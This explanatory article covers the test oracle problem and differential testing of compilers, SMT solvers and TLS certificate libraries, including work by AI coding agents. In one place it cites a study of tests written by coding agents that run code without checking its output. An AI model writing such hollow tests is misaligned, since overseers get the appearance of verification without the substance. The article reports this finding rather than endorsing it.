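# The test oracle problem: checking AI-written code when the right answer is unknown

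## What is the test oracle problem?

Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and judging whether it did what it should. Computers can choose the inputs and run the program, but judging the outputs requires a way to tell right ones from wrong ones, which software engineers call a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The test oracle problem is that for many programs, nobody has an oracle, or the one they have is impractical to use. This problem has received much less attention than the problem of finding good inputs. Barr and colleagues point out that by 2015 researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating inputs automatically, but that work doesn't give testers a way to judge whether the outputs are right.

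### The basic terms

Imagine a program that finds the shortest route between two towns. Its input is a map of one-way roads, each with a length of zero or more, plus a starting town and a destination. The program returns a route and its length. One map has three towns, P, Q and R, and three roads: P to Q (10 km), P to R (3 km) and R to Q (4 km). From P to Q, a correct program returns the route P–R–Q and the length 7 km.

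A *specification* is a formal or prose statement of what a program should do. For the route program, it might require a shortest route from start to destination that follows roads in their permitted direction, along with the sum of that route's road lengths. Written specifications can be incomplete or mistaken. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) reserves the word "specification" for an ideal statement of what people really want, because the documents programmers work from often differ from that ideal.

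A *test* runs the program on a particular input, such as the three-town map and the trip from P to Q. An *oracle* is whatever decides whether the output is correct. Here it could be a person who worked out "7 km" by hand and wrote it down to compare with the output. Some tests have no oracle. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), a study of tests written by coding agents (language models that write, run and revise code over many steps), describes test functions that run the code but never check the output, so they fail only if the program crashes.

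Oracles can make two kinds of mistakes. A *false alarm* occurs when the check rejects a correct program. Staats and colleagues describe an oracle that expects 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, although the application needs no more accuracy than that. Similarly, if two routes tie for shortest and the route program's oracle expects one of them, it will reject a program that returns the other. A *missed fault* occurs when the check accepts a wrong output. An oracle that checks only that the returned length is a non-negative number will miss almost all faults.

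Staats and colleagues express the two errors as a pair of implications. Write corr(t, p, s) for "program p satisfies specification s on test t", and o(t, p) for "the oracle passes program p on test t". Then:

- an oracle is *complete* if corr(t, p, s) ⇒ o(t, p), so that it never raises a false alarm;
- an oracle is *sound* if o(t, p) ⇒ corr(t, p, s), so that it never misses a fault.

An oracle that passes everything is complete, and one that fails everything is sound, but it is hard to make an oracle that is both. Testers design most oracles to be complete, according to Staats and colleagues, but sound ones are rare because an oracle usually checks only some of what a program does.

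Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls the infallible oracle a myth. A program that adds 2 and 2 and gets 4 matches the expected output, but it is broken if it takes ten hours. The tester can add a time limit to the oracle, but the program might also change memory, alter files on the disk or send something to the printer, and nobody can list everything it might disturb. Kaner therefore defines an oracle more loosely, as a tool that helps someone decide whether the program passed.

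### Two faulty route programs

Consider two faulty versions of the route program. Version A finds the right route but doubles the length. Version B returns the route with the fewest roads, along with that route's true length. For the trip from P to Q they give:

| Program | Route | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | P–R–Q | 7 km |
| Version A | P–R–Q | 14 km |
| Version B | P–Q | 10 km |

A programmer could plausibly make either mistake. Version A might count every road twice, and version B ignores the lengths when it searches. Each version still gives the right answer on some inputs. Version A is right when the shortest length is zero, as when the start and the destination are the same town. Version B is right whenever the shortest route also uses the fewest roads, which on a real map will often be true of neighbouring towns.

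On a map with three roads, anyone can work out the answer and see both mistakes. This quickly becomes impossible as maps grow. If a road runs in each direction between every pair of towns, five towns give 16 routes from one town to another that visit no town twice, and twenty towns give about 17 quadrillion. A tester who looks at version B's output on a map of that size sees a legal route with a correct length, but cannot tell by eye whether a shorter route exists.

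### Weyuker's argument

The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker wrote about this difficulty in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982). She observed that research on testing was mostly about selecting inputs, and that researchers took for granted that a tester could routinely determine whether the output was correct. She called this belief the *oracle assumption* and thought it was usually false. In a 1980 version of the paper, which Kaner quotes, she wrote that "it is unusual for … an oracle to be pragmatically attainable or even to exist".

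Weyuker calls a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if determining the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. The term is a little misleading, because anyone can run a non-testable program on as many inputs as they like, but they can't tell from the outputs whether it is correct. Since the second condition is about difficulty, testability depends partly on the tester. On a map of twenty towns, the route program is non-testable for someone with only pencil and paper, but becomes testable if they have another route program they trust.

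She describes three classes of such programs:

1. Programs that people write in order to find out the answer. If anyone already knew the answer, there would be no need for the program.
2. Programs that produce so much output that nobody can check all of it. A tester may verify a few lines of a very long report and hope that the rest is like them.
3. Programs about which the tester has a misconception. There are then two specifications, the real one and the one in the tester's head, and the tester compares the output with the wrong one.

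Misconceptions differ from the other classes because the tester has an oracle and trusts it. Someone who believes that "shortest" means "fewest roads" will pass version B of the route program and reject the correct version. Running more tests will make this person more confident without revealing the mistake.

Patel and Hierons (2018) note in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* that later authors use "non-testable" and "oracle problem" interchangeably. They define an oracle as the mechanism that predicts the expected outcome and compares the output with it. On that strict definition, a tester who cannot predict the answer has no oracle. But a tester can often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one, and Weyuker calls a check that does this a *partial oracle*.

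Her business example is a balance sheet that lists a large corporation's total assets as $300. A reader can reject that figure without knowing the true one. Kaner gives a similar example from arithmetic. Few people know offhand what 1.465732 × 2.74312 is, but they can tell that a program that answers 7,000,000 is wrong.

Simple mathematics can help a partial oracle reject more wrong answers. Weyuker suggests several ways to do this for numerical code. In one example, a tester wants to check a program's output for sin 42°. Many people remember that sin 30° is 0.5 and sin 45° is about 0.7071. The sine rises all the way between these angles, so sin 42° must lie between the two values. The curve also bends downwards in this range, so it stays above the straight line joining its values at 30° and 45°. Since 42° is four fifths of the way from 30° to 45°, the line's height there is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2071,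 or about 0.6657. Any output below 0.6657 or above 0.7071 is therefore wrong. The true value is about 0.6691, so a program that returned 0.68 would pass the check despite being wrong.

In the terms of Staats and colleagues, the bounds on sin 42° are an oracle that is complete but not sound. If the program fails the check, it must be wrong, provided the mathematics behind the check is right. If it passes, it may still be wrong. The same is true of most checks people use when they have no full oracle.

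### Where oracles come from

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by the source of the verdict. They counted 317 on specified oracles, 245 on derived oracles and 76 on implicit oracles. The remaining 56 cover cases where no automated oracle is available and a person has to judge.

A *specified* oracle checks a program against a formal specification. An early system, DAISTS, used equations. For a stack, where the last item added is the first removed, an equation might state that pushing an item on and then popping it off leaves the stack unchanged, unless it was already full. DAISTS ran both sides of each equation on test inputs and reported a failure if they disagreed. A more familiar kind of specified oracle is the assertion, a true-or-false condition that a programmer puts in the code and the computer checks as the program runs.

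The main problem with specified oracles is that programmers seldom write formal specifications, and those that exist soon fall out of date. Even a good specification may be hard to use as an oracle. For example, it takes one line to specify that no other route is shorter, but checking this directly means examining every other route. Barr and colleagues add that formal specifications are often so abstract that matching them to a program's concrete output is also difficult.

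A *derived* oracle takes its verdict from some other source of information about the program, such as an earlier version, the documentation, a relation that should hold between several runs, a separately written program for the same task (a reference program), or a record of past runs. The tool Daikon, for example, runs a program on many inputs and proposes statements that held every time, which later runs must then satisfy. But past runs show only what the program does, which may not be what it should do. If all roads have whole-number lengths, version A of the route program always returns an even number. A tool that learned from its runs could adopt this as a rule, and would then report an error when somebody fixed the bug. People can filter the proposed statements, but not very reliably. In one study that Barr and colleagues cite, people misclassified half of the incorrect statements that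 Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs.

*Implicit* oracles check for behaviour that is wrong in nearly every program, such as crashing, freezing, or writing to memory that does not belong to it. Because they need no specification or understanding of the task, they are easy to apply on a large scale but reveal very little about whether an answer is right. Versions A and B both run without crashing, so an implicit oracle passes them. Crashing may be acceptable, however, in systems whose purpose is to find crashes, as Barr and colleagues mention.

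When none of these will do, a *human* has to look at the output and decide whether it is correct. People know many things that nobody wrote down, such as the conventions of a trade or what users will find absurd, which gives them an advantage over automated oracles. They are also slow and expensive, so most of the research in this group aims to save their time. Some researchers reduce the number and length of the tests, while others try to make the inputs easier to understand. Afshan and colleagues, whose work Barr and colleagues describe, generated text inputs that resembled natural language and found that people evaluated them faster and more accurately than arbitrary strings. Outsourcing the judgement to strangers on the internet has also proved feasible, but only if they have enough documentation to tell a correct output from an incorrect one.

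### Code written by AI

AI-written code strains the human oracle most. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product whose million or so lines of code were written entirely by coding agents over five months. The team's capacity for human checking became the bottleneck, and human review of changes became optional. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers to estimate that agents working alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741% but software releases by only 20%. The paper attributes this gap to human bottlenecks such as review. Reviewers need not give up, however. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports on a working paper by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who studied 655 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 44% and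 the time to approve a change by 56%, while bug reports per developer did not change significantly. But careful reading helps only if the reader can recognise a correct solution, and a model may write code for a task that none of its evaluators could solve. The evaluators are then in the same position as someone testing a program in Weyuker's first class, which was written because nobody knew the answer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz) defines *scalable oversight* for code as the effort to make sure that people's ability to verify what AI produces grows as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

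## What can be learned by comparing two programs?

A tester who does not know the right answer can run a second program for the same task on the same inputs and see whether the two agree. Weyuker called the second program a pseudo-oracle. She called the practice of writing one *dual coding*, and noted that developers had until recently reserved it for highly critical software, since writing everything twice is too expensive for most projects. But some tasks, such as compiling C, already have several programs, written by rival companies or by volunteers, and comparing them takes little more than computer time. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer maker Digital tested its own C compiler against others. McKeeman named the method *differential testing*. The tester runs two or more programs on the same inputs and investigates every disagreement. This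 makes it possible to try millions of inputs without knowing any of the right answers, because only the disagreements need a person's attention.

### The method on the route program

For the route program, the second program can be very simple. It lists every route from the start to the destination that visits no town twice, adds up the roads in each, and returns the smallest total. This exhaustive search is slow, but it is only a few lines long and easy to get right. Testing then goes as follows:

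1. *Generate an input.* A piece of code called the generator draws a random map of, say, five towns, gives each road a random length, and picks a start and a destination.
2. *Run every program* on that map.
3. *Compare the outputs.* The tester compares only the lengths, since tied routes would cause false alarms.
4. *Reduce the failing input.* If the lengths differ, a tool deletes roads and towns one at a time, and keeps each deletion as long as the programs still disagree.
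5. *Decide which program is wrong.* A person looks at the small map that remains.

On the map of P, Q and R, the exhaustive search returns the correct 7 km. Versions A and B do not, so comparing either one with the search reveals its error. A few random maps will usually be enough to reveal an error in either version.

The reduced maps also give clues about what went wrong. For version A, the tool can delete everything except two towns and the road between them, because the doubling still occurs. For version B, it has to keep all three roads between P, Q and R. If it deletes any of them, the route with the fewest roads is also the shortest, and version B gives the right answer. A programmer who sees that version B fails only when a route with more roads is shorter has nearly found the mistake.

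The tester has to exclude maps where no road leads to the destination. The specification does not define what to return for these maps, so one program might return −1 and another an error message without either being wrong. This problem is much worse when comparing compilers.

When two programs disagree and the specification allows only one answer, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. With three or more programs, the tester can take a vote, but this is only a rule of thumb. On the map of P, Q and R, the correct program, version A and version B all give different lengths, so a tester with only those three programs and no exhaustive search would have no majority. If two programmers had both made version B's mistake, their programs would outvote the correct one. If all the programs share a fault, they agree and the tester does not detect it. How often separately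 written programs share faults is an empirical question, and the answer varies between kinds of software.

The exhaustive search is also practical only for small maps. With ten towns there are at most about 110,000 routes, which a computer can check almost instantly. At a billion routes per second, twenty towns would take about 200 days and twenty-five towns more than two million years. The search therefore cannot expose faults that appear only on large maps. For example, a program that stores each town's number in a single byte will confuse towns once there are more than 256. To test large maps, the tester needs a second fast program, which is harder to trust than the exhaustive search.

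### Compilers and undefined behaviour

A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Most compilers also optimise the program, rearranging it to make it faster. Mistakes in this step can cause a *miscompilation*, in which the compiler, without warning, produces code that does something the source program does not allow. Checking the instructions of a large program by hand is impractical, but a tester can compile the program with both GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source compilers, then run both versions and compare what they print. A tester with only one compiler can compile the program with the optimiser on and off, or compile several equivalent variants of the program, and compare what those versions print.

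McKeeman found that the hard part was generating good inputs. A string of random characters is a legitimate test, but a compiler will nearly always reject it at once, leaving most of the compiler's code untested. McKeeman therefore defined seven levels of test quality, from random characters, through programs with correct grammar, to programs that run and print enough to make differences visible. Tests at the lower levels still exposed some bugs, such as a compiler that could not handle the number 0x000001 if it had too many leading zeros. Programs that compile and run can reveal miscompilations, such as a wrong answer for the expression `x != 0 ? x/x : 1`, which equals 1 for every whole number x.

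These comparisons can mislead in C, because the language's standard deliberately leaves many situations undefined. For example, a typical C integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and if a program adds 1 to that number, the standard allows any result. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) observed in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* that Intel's compiler, GCC and LLVM all treated `(x+1)>x` as true for every x, even though they computed the largest integer plus 1 as the most negative integer. A program that prints whether x+1 is greater than x could therefore print 1 with one compiler and 0 with another when x is the largest integer, and both compilers would be correct.

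The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of *undefined behaviour* and 52 kinds of *unspecified behaviour*, where the compiler has a choice, such as the order in which to evaluate a function's arguments. A program with either may have no single right output, so any disagreement between compilers could be a false alarm. When compilers disagreed, McKeeman's system generated the program again with a check around each arithmetic operation, and discarded it if a check failed. Yang and colleagues point out that these checks covered only a small part of the undefined behaviours.

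### Csmith

Yang and colleagues built Csmith to generate random C programs that avoid all of them. It writes each program piece by piece and throws away any piece that its analysis cannot show to be safe. It prevents some hazards by giving every variable a starting value and never writing a function that calls itself. It also tracks where each pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) might lead, so that the program never uses an address that is no longer valid. Csmith can't predict what numbers the program will compute, so it wraps risky arithmetic in small functions that check its safety as the program runs. At the end, each program prints a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of its global variables. If a compiler gets one of those values wrong, the checksum will almost certainly change.

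Csmith cannot predict the checksum, so the researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums. They always found a clear majority, and never saw two unrelated compilers print the same wrong checksum. Their explanation is that most of the bugs were in optimisers, which work on an internal version of the program that differs greatly from one compiler to another. They checked failing programs by hand, so they would have noticed if the majority was wrong, but they could not have noticed a mistake that every compiler made.

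In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others, and the commercial ones did both within a few hours. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release until someone fixes them. Yang and colleagues put the cost at less than $1,000 per bug, including salaries.

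Csmith also found miscompilations in CompCert, a compiler whose developers have proved mathematically that much of it translates programs correctly. These errors were only in parts that the proofs did not cover, and the main developer then extended the proofs, partly in response. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and Csmith could not find a miscompilation in its development version. This result is stronger evidence because Csmith had found miscompilations in every other compiler tested. However, Csmith's programs contained no text strings, fractional numbers or recursion, so they did not test how CompCert handles those.

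### YARPGen

Csmith puts a safety check around every risky operation, which can hide the code patterns that optimisers look for. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) describes YARPGen, a generator that instead works out the value of every variable as it writes the program. If an operation would be undefined for those values, YARPGen replaces it with a similar one that is safe. For instance, negating the most negative integer is undefined because the result is too large to store, so YARPGen changes −x to +x when x has that value.

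Because YARPGen keeps track of all the values, it can also compute what the finished program should print. Nobody can say what an arbitrary large program should print, but a generator can avoid this oracle problem by producing only programs whose output it works out along the way. The 2020 version still relied on comparing compilers, because a fixed prediction interferes with reduction. When a tool deletes a line from the program, the correct output may change, which would make the prediction useless.

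*Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2023) describes the second version, which does both. That version needs the predictions for languages that have only one compiler, such as Intel's ISPC. One ISPC bug affected every mode of the compiler, so comparing the modes with each other would not have revealed it.

The table gives the GCC and LLVM bugs from each campaign.

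| Generator | Testing period | GCC bugs | LLVM bugs | Miscompilations among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith (2011) | 3 years | 79 | 202 | 95 of 281 |
| YARPGen (2020) | 2 years | 83 | 62 | 60 of 145 |
| YARPGen, second version (2023) | 3 years | 66 | 28 | 37 of 94 |

The YARPGen campaigns also found 76 bugs in Intel's C++ compiler and 28 in two other Intel compilers. In all three campaigns, more than half of the GCC and LLVM bugs made the compiler crash or hang, which an implicit oracle can detect without comparison. Comparison, or a predicted answer, exposed the rest. These bugs are more dangerous, because a programmer whose compiler crashes at least knows something is wrong.

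### Reducing a failing program

Yang and colleagues found the most crashes with large random programs, averaging 81 kilobytes. Compiler developers will not read a program that long to find the line that matters, and they may reasonably suspect that the program itself is wrong. A reduction tool solves this by shortening the program through trial and error. It removes a part, compiles and runs what is left, and keeps the smaller version if the compilers still disagree. Otherwise it puts the part back and tries another change. McKeeman's reducer used 23 kinds of change, such as removing a statement or replacing a constant with 1. It typically cut programs of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, and often needed 10,000 or more compilations.

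In *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs*, Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012) show a program of about a dozen lines, exactly as their reducer left it. It stores the number 30155 and prints it twice, first from 16 bits of memory and then from only the lowest 13 of them. Those 13 bits hold 30155 − 3 × 8192 = 5579. A signed 13-bit number can only run from −4096 to 4095, so these bits represent 5579 − 8192 = −2613. The program should print 30155 and then −2613, but with GCC 4.4.0 it printed 30155 both times. Nobody could judge the program's output before reduction, but now a developer can check it with pencil and paper and so serve as the oracle.

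Reducing a test program automatically can also lose the original bug. In another example from Regehr and colleagues, a program sets x to 2 and returns x + 1. One compiler correctly gives 3, and a faulty one gives something else. Suppose the reducer deletes the line that sets x. The program now reads a variable that has no value, which is undefined behaviour, and GCC and LLVM's C compiler return different results for it on a common Linux system. Because the results still differ, the reducer keeps the deletion, even though the難 original bug is no longer what causes the difference. Regehr and colleagues therefore designed reducers that avoid undefined behaviour at each step. These usually shrank programs of 37 to 297 kilobytes to less than half a kilobyte. Developers have good reason to be wary of reports that skip this work. The maker of the Keil C compiler said that fewer than 1% of the bug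 reports it received were actually bugs.

### Failing programs and distinct bugs

A single bug can make thousands of random programs fail. For *Taming Compiler Fuzzers*, Chen, Groce and colleagues ran Csmith on an old version of GCC for a few days and collected 3,799 failing programs, which came from 46 bugs. Some bugs turned up thousands of times more often than others. The number of failing programs is therefore a poor measure of how many bugs a compiler has, and the common bugs can make the rare ones hard to find. Chen and colleagues know of several industrial developers who stopped using Csmith while it was still finding bugs, because sorting through the results each morning took too long.

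Crashes are fairly easy to sort because the compiler usually prints an error message that identifies where it failed, but miscompilations leave no such message. Livinskii and colleagues' 2020 system finds which of the compiler's optimisation steps must be switched off for the wrong output to disappear, and groups the failing programs by that step. This is a useful clue, but two different bugs can lead to the same step. Chen and colleagues instead rank the failing programs so that very different ones come first. In their tests, a developer working down the ranked list would find all the miscompilation bugs 2.6 times faster than one who read the programs in random order. The surest method is to fix a bug and see which programs stop failing, but that requires a developer who is willing to fix it. McKeeman reported that developers who already had a backlog of customer complaints did not welcome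 a machine that kept reporting more bugs.

### Language models as testers

By 2026, language models were doing much of this work. *FeatureFuzz* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to write the test programs. One model extracted short descriptions of the code that had triggered 18,158 past GCC bugs. Two others combine these descriptions and turn each combination into a new program. In 24-hour runs on GCC and LLVM, FeatureFuzz found 167 distinct crashes, 2.78 times as many as the next-best tool, while YARPGen found none. A separate 72-hour run led to 122 bug reports, of which developers had confirmed 106 and marked 4 as duplicates.

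FeatureFuzz only watches for crashes and doesn't compare outputs, so it can't detect miscompilations, which YARPGen's comparisons are mainly meant to find. Its programs also wouldn't be much use for comparison as they stand, because only about 40% of them are valid. One of the paper's examples deliberately reads past the end of an array, which is undefined behavior. A compiler that crashes on such a program still has a bug, but different outputs from two compiled versions of the program wouldn't be evidence of one.

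Lebar (2026), in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, looked for miscompilations by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs. In January 2026, Lebar, a compiler engineer, worked with OpenAI's coding agent Codex to write a fuzzer that ran random programs through part of LLVM and checked that they behaved the same before and after. It found five bugs in a few weeks. In May, Lebar applied the same technique to ptxas, the compiler that produces the final instructions for NVIDIA's graphics processors, and had 40 miscompiled programs after three days and about 80 a week later.

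Lebar put the difference down to better models. This time the agent wrote the whole fuzzer, and Lebar never looked at the code. The agent decided which instructions could be combined without undefined behaviour, and cut down each failing program, often taking an hour or more on one. NVIDIA does not publish the source code of ptxas, so Lebar could not fix a bug and carry on. Instead, the agent changed the generator after each discovery to avoid triggering the same bug again. Even so, Lebar thinks that some of the 40 failing programs share a bug. The result also depends on the agent's judgement about undefined behaviour. Similar work on LLVM's compiler for AMD graphics processors found failures at about the same rate, and AMD had fixed five of the bugs by the time Lebar wrote.

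When these fuzzers slowed down, Lebar asked Claude to run 50 agents at a time that read LLVM's source code and looked for mistakes. The agents reported a bug every four minutes in the AMD part, and almost two a minute in the part for ordinary PC processors. This cost more than $10,000 in an afternoon, compared with roughly $1,000 for a few days of fuzzing. The reports were also less reliable, because the agents relied on their own judgement and were sometimes mistaken, whereas every bug from the fuzzers came with a program that demonstrably went wrong. But one report described a serious fault that a fuzzer would probably have missed. LLVM was splitting in two a memory write that had to happen in a single step, which would corrupt data only rarely. Lebar concluded that, with enough money, it would be better to skip the fuzzing, but had by then checked only about a fifth of the agents' reports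 on the PC compiler.

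## What has comparison found in logic solvers and in web certificate checkers?

Logic solvers are easier to compare than C compilers, because when two compilers disagree about a program with undefined behaviour, both may be right. Solvers answer a mathematical question with yes or no, so if two give opposite answers, one of them is wrong. Programs that check the identity of websites also answer yes or no, but their developers work from long prose standards that two careful readers may interpret differently.

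### Opposite answers from logic solvers

An SMT solver takes a logical formula and decides whether any values of its variables make it true. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where a theory is a subject such as arithmetic or text strings. If x and y are whole numbers, the formula "x < 3 and y > 1" is satisfiable, for example by x = 0 and y = 2. Adding "and x > y" makes it unsatisfiable, because y must be at least 2, so x would have to be at least 3, which contradicts "x < 3".

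Other software relies on these answers. For instance, to check that a program never reads past the end of an array, a verification tool can write a formula that is satisfiable only if some input causes such a read. If the solver wrongly returns "unsatisfiable", the tool declares an unsafe program safe.

A formula either has a satisfying assignment or it doesn't, so if one solver returns "satisfiable" and another "unsatisfiable", one of them is wrong. A solver that returns "satisfiable" can also give the values it found, and anyone can check them by substituting them into the formula. An "unsatisfiable" answer can't be checked this way, because it is a claim about every possible assignment, and there may be infinitely many. Some solvers can write a proof of unsatisfiability for a separate program to check.

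Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025), in *Once4All*, use this difference to find which solver is at fault when solvers disagree. They evaluate the formula with the assignment from the solver that returned "satisfiable". If the formula comes out true, the solver that returned "unsatisfiable" is wrong. If it comes out false, the assignment is invalid, though another might still satisfy the formula. Solver developers call a wrong verdict a *soundness bug* and count crashes and invalid assignments separately. This use of the word differs from that of Staats and colleagues in "sound" oracles.

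### Formulas with known answers

In 2009 Robert Brummayer and Armin Biere presented a fuzzer that built random formulas from a grammar, and a tool that shrank the formulas that made solvers fail. They found bugs in many of the solvers of the time. Barrett (2009), in *New SMT debugging tools available*, told other solver developers that many of them had already "vowed never to make a new release without first running these tools". Solvers improved, and over the next ten years nearly all the critical bugs in the two leading ones, Z3 and CVC4, were discovered when they broke a user's application.

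Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, found a way to test a solver without a second one. *Semantic fusion* joins two formulas whose answers are known into a new formula whose answer follows from theirs. One of their examples starts with two satisfiable formulas:

- x > 0 and x > 1, which is true if x = 2;
- y < 0 and y < 1, which is true if y = −1.

The method introduces a new variable z, which stands for x + y. It follows that x equals z − y, and y equals z − x. The tool joins the two formulas with "and", then replaces some of the x's and y's, chosen at random, with these expressions. Replacing the second x and the first y gives:

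x > 0 and z − y > 1 and z − x < 0 and y < 1

The old values still satisfy the formula, with z = 2 + (−1) = 1. The four conditions become 2 > 0, 2 > 1, −1 < 0 and −1 < 1, all true. However, the formula now links the variables. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", it has a soundness bug.

Fusing unsatisfiable formulas takes more care. "x > 0 and x < 0" is unsatisfiable, but replacing the second x with z − y gives "x > 0 and z − y < 0", which is true for x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0. z − y can replace x only if z equals x + y, so the tool adds that equation to the formula. It also joins the two original formulas with "or", so the solver must refute both.

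Their tool, YinYang, generated about 800 million formulas over four months in 2019. Developers confirmed 45 distinct bugs in Z3 and CVC4, including 29 soundness bugs. When Winterer and colleagues joined the original formulas behind 50 of the reported bugs without fusion's variable replacement, they triggered only 5 of the bugs again. Z3 and CVC4 both returned "satisfiable" on one unsatisfiable formula about text strings, so comparing their answers would not have exposed the error.

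The known answers are correct only if the original formulas are labeled correctly. Winterer and colleagues got these labels from Z3 and cross-checked them with CVC4, the same solvers they then tested. A wrong label is unlikely because most of the formulas were standard benchmarks that both solvers had run on before, but the method still depends on the solvers for its labels. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020) also builds formulas known to be satisfiable, so it treats any "unsatisfiable" result as a bug.

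### Changing one operator at a time

The same three researchers soon found many more bugs by going back to comparison. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) describes OpFuzz, a tool of 212 lines that takes an existing formula and swaps one operator for another that accepts the same kinds of values. It might change > to =, but never > to +, because a solver would reject the result as meaningless. One of their examples takes two steps:

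1. The original formula is 2a/a > a × a > 1, where a is a real number.
2. Changing the first > to = makes every part equal: 2a/a = a × a = 1.
3. Changing the second × to / gives 2a/a = a/a = 1.

The last formula can be true only when a is zero. For any other a, 2a/a is 2 and a/a is 1, but when a is zero, both fractions are 0/0. SMT-LIB, the solvers' common input language, lets a division by zero have any value, provided that the same division always has the same value, whereas in C, dividing a whole number by zero is undefined behaviour. If 0/0 is 1, the formula is true, so the correct answer is "satisfiable". Z3 returned "unsatisfiable", which a tester can treat as a fault because SMT-LIB defines even this case.

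In a year, OpFuzz led to 1,092 bug reports, of which developers confirmed 819 as distinct bugs. There were 184 soundness bugs, 157 in Z3 and 27 in CVC4. Yet the changed formulas exercised little code that the originals had not. On a sample of 1,000 formulas, the share of Z3's lines that ran at least once rose from 33.2% to 33.5%. Most of these bugs were therefore probably in code that earlier tests had run with different values.

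Later tools found more bugs. In *Validating SMT Solvers for Correctness and Performance via Grammar-Based Enumeration*, Winterer and Su (2024) worked systematically through the formulas that a grammar allows and found 102 bugs, and developers confirmed 84 of them. Sun and colleagues built Once4All, which uses the language model GPT-4 to keep up with new solver features. Earlier researchers had asked models to write formulas directly, and about half were invalid. Once4All instead gives GPT-4 the solvers' documentation and has it write generators, which then produce formulas without using the model again.

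| Tool | Bugs | Soundness bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YinYang (2020) | 45 | 29 | 64% |
| OpFuzz (2020) | 819 | 184 | 22% |
| Once4All (2025) | 45 | 4 | 9% |

The first two rows count confirmed bugs, while the last counts reported bugs, of which developers had confirmed 43. The falling share doesn't show that solvers now give fewer wrong answers, because the tools tested different parts of the solvers. YinYang tested only arithmetic and strings in the solvers' default modes, while Once4All also covers recent extensions, and 35 of its 45 bugs were crashes. Some of these extensions exist in only one solver, so Sun and colleagues compare different versions of that solver, which cannot expose a mistake that has been there from the start. Researchers now also test for slow answers, as in *Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers* (2026).

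Comparison can also help an AI system write a solver. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code build one for a single theory, equality between unspecified functions. They wrote none of the code and inspected it only minimally. The first version could not handle "and" and "or". The agent later wrote a random formula generator and a script that compared its solver with an established one. Given a formula that its solver had answered wrongly, the agent could fix the bug on its own. The finished version solved 7,468 benchmark formulas, close to Z3's 7,500.

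For satisfiable formulas, a second solver checked the assignments. For unsatisfiable ones, Janota and Olšák asked the agent to make its solver produce proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Lean accepted 285 of 4,169 proofs (about 7%). The rest failed because Lean ran out of time or could not fill in missing steps, and Janota and Olšák found no incorrect proofs among them. Checking those remaining answers still requires comparing solvers.

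### What a browser must check

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the server sends it a *certificate*, a file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the certificate to vouch for that link. The browser comes with a list of trusted authorities, called roots. A root can authorise a lower authority, which may authorise another, so the browser often receives a chain of certificates from the website up to a root. This exchange is part of TLS, the protocol protecting most web traffic, and of its predecessor, SSL. If the browser accepts a false certificate, a malicious Wi-Fi operator can impersonate the bank.

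Brubaker, Jana and colleagues (2014), in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, list the main checks:

- The authority above has signed each certificate, and the chain ends at a trusted root.
- The current time is within every certificate's period of validity.
- Each authority in the chain has permission to issue certificates, and has kept to any limits on which sites it may certify or how many further authorities may follow it.
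- Each key is for the purpose at hand, such as identifying a server.
- The browser understands every optional field, or *extension*, that the certificate marks as critical.
- The name in the certificate matches the website.

Most browsers and other programs leave much of their certificate checking to a TLS library. Developers had tested these libraries with very few certificates, between 9 and 64 in the six cases that Brubaker and colleagues counted. As with compilers, random characters used as test input would almost never have got past the first check.

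### Frankencerts

Brubaker and colleagues scanned the internet and collected 243,246 real certificates. Their generator built new ones, called *frankencerts*, by taking each field from a different certificate chosen at random. It then added up to ten extensions, giving rare values the same chance as common ones. It sometimes changed whether an extension was marked critical, and it made some extension values from scratch. It then created a new key, filled in the issuer's name and signed the certificate with a test authority that all the libraries trusted. Without these last steps, the libraries would have rejected every frankencert before reaching the later checks.

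Unlike Csmith's programs, frankencerts often break the rules, because a certificate checker's main job is to detect violations. The researchers tested eight libraries on 8,127,600 frankencerts and recorded whether each library accepted the certificate or which error it gave. They counted each distinct combination of results as one discrepancy and found 208. They then read the source code and traced these to 15 underlying causes. They had planned to include a ninth library, cryptlib, but found that it didn't verify the certificate chain. A comment in place of the verification code explained that this was too risky to turn on by default.

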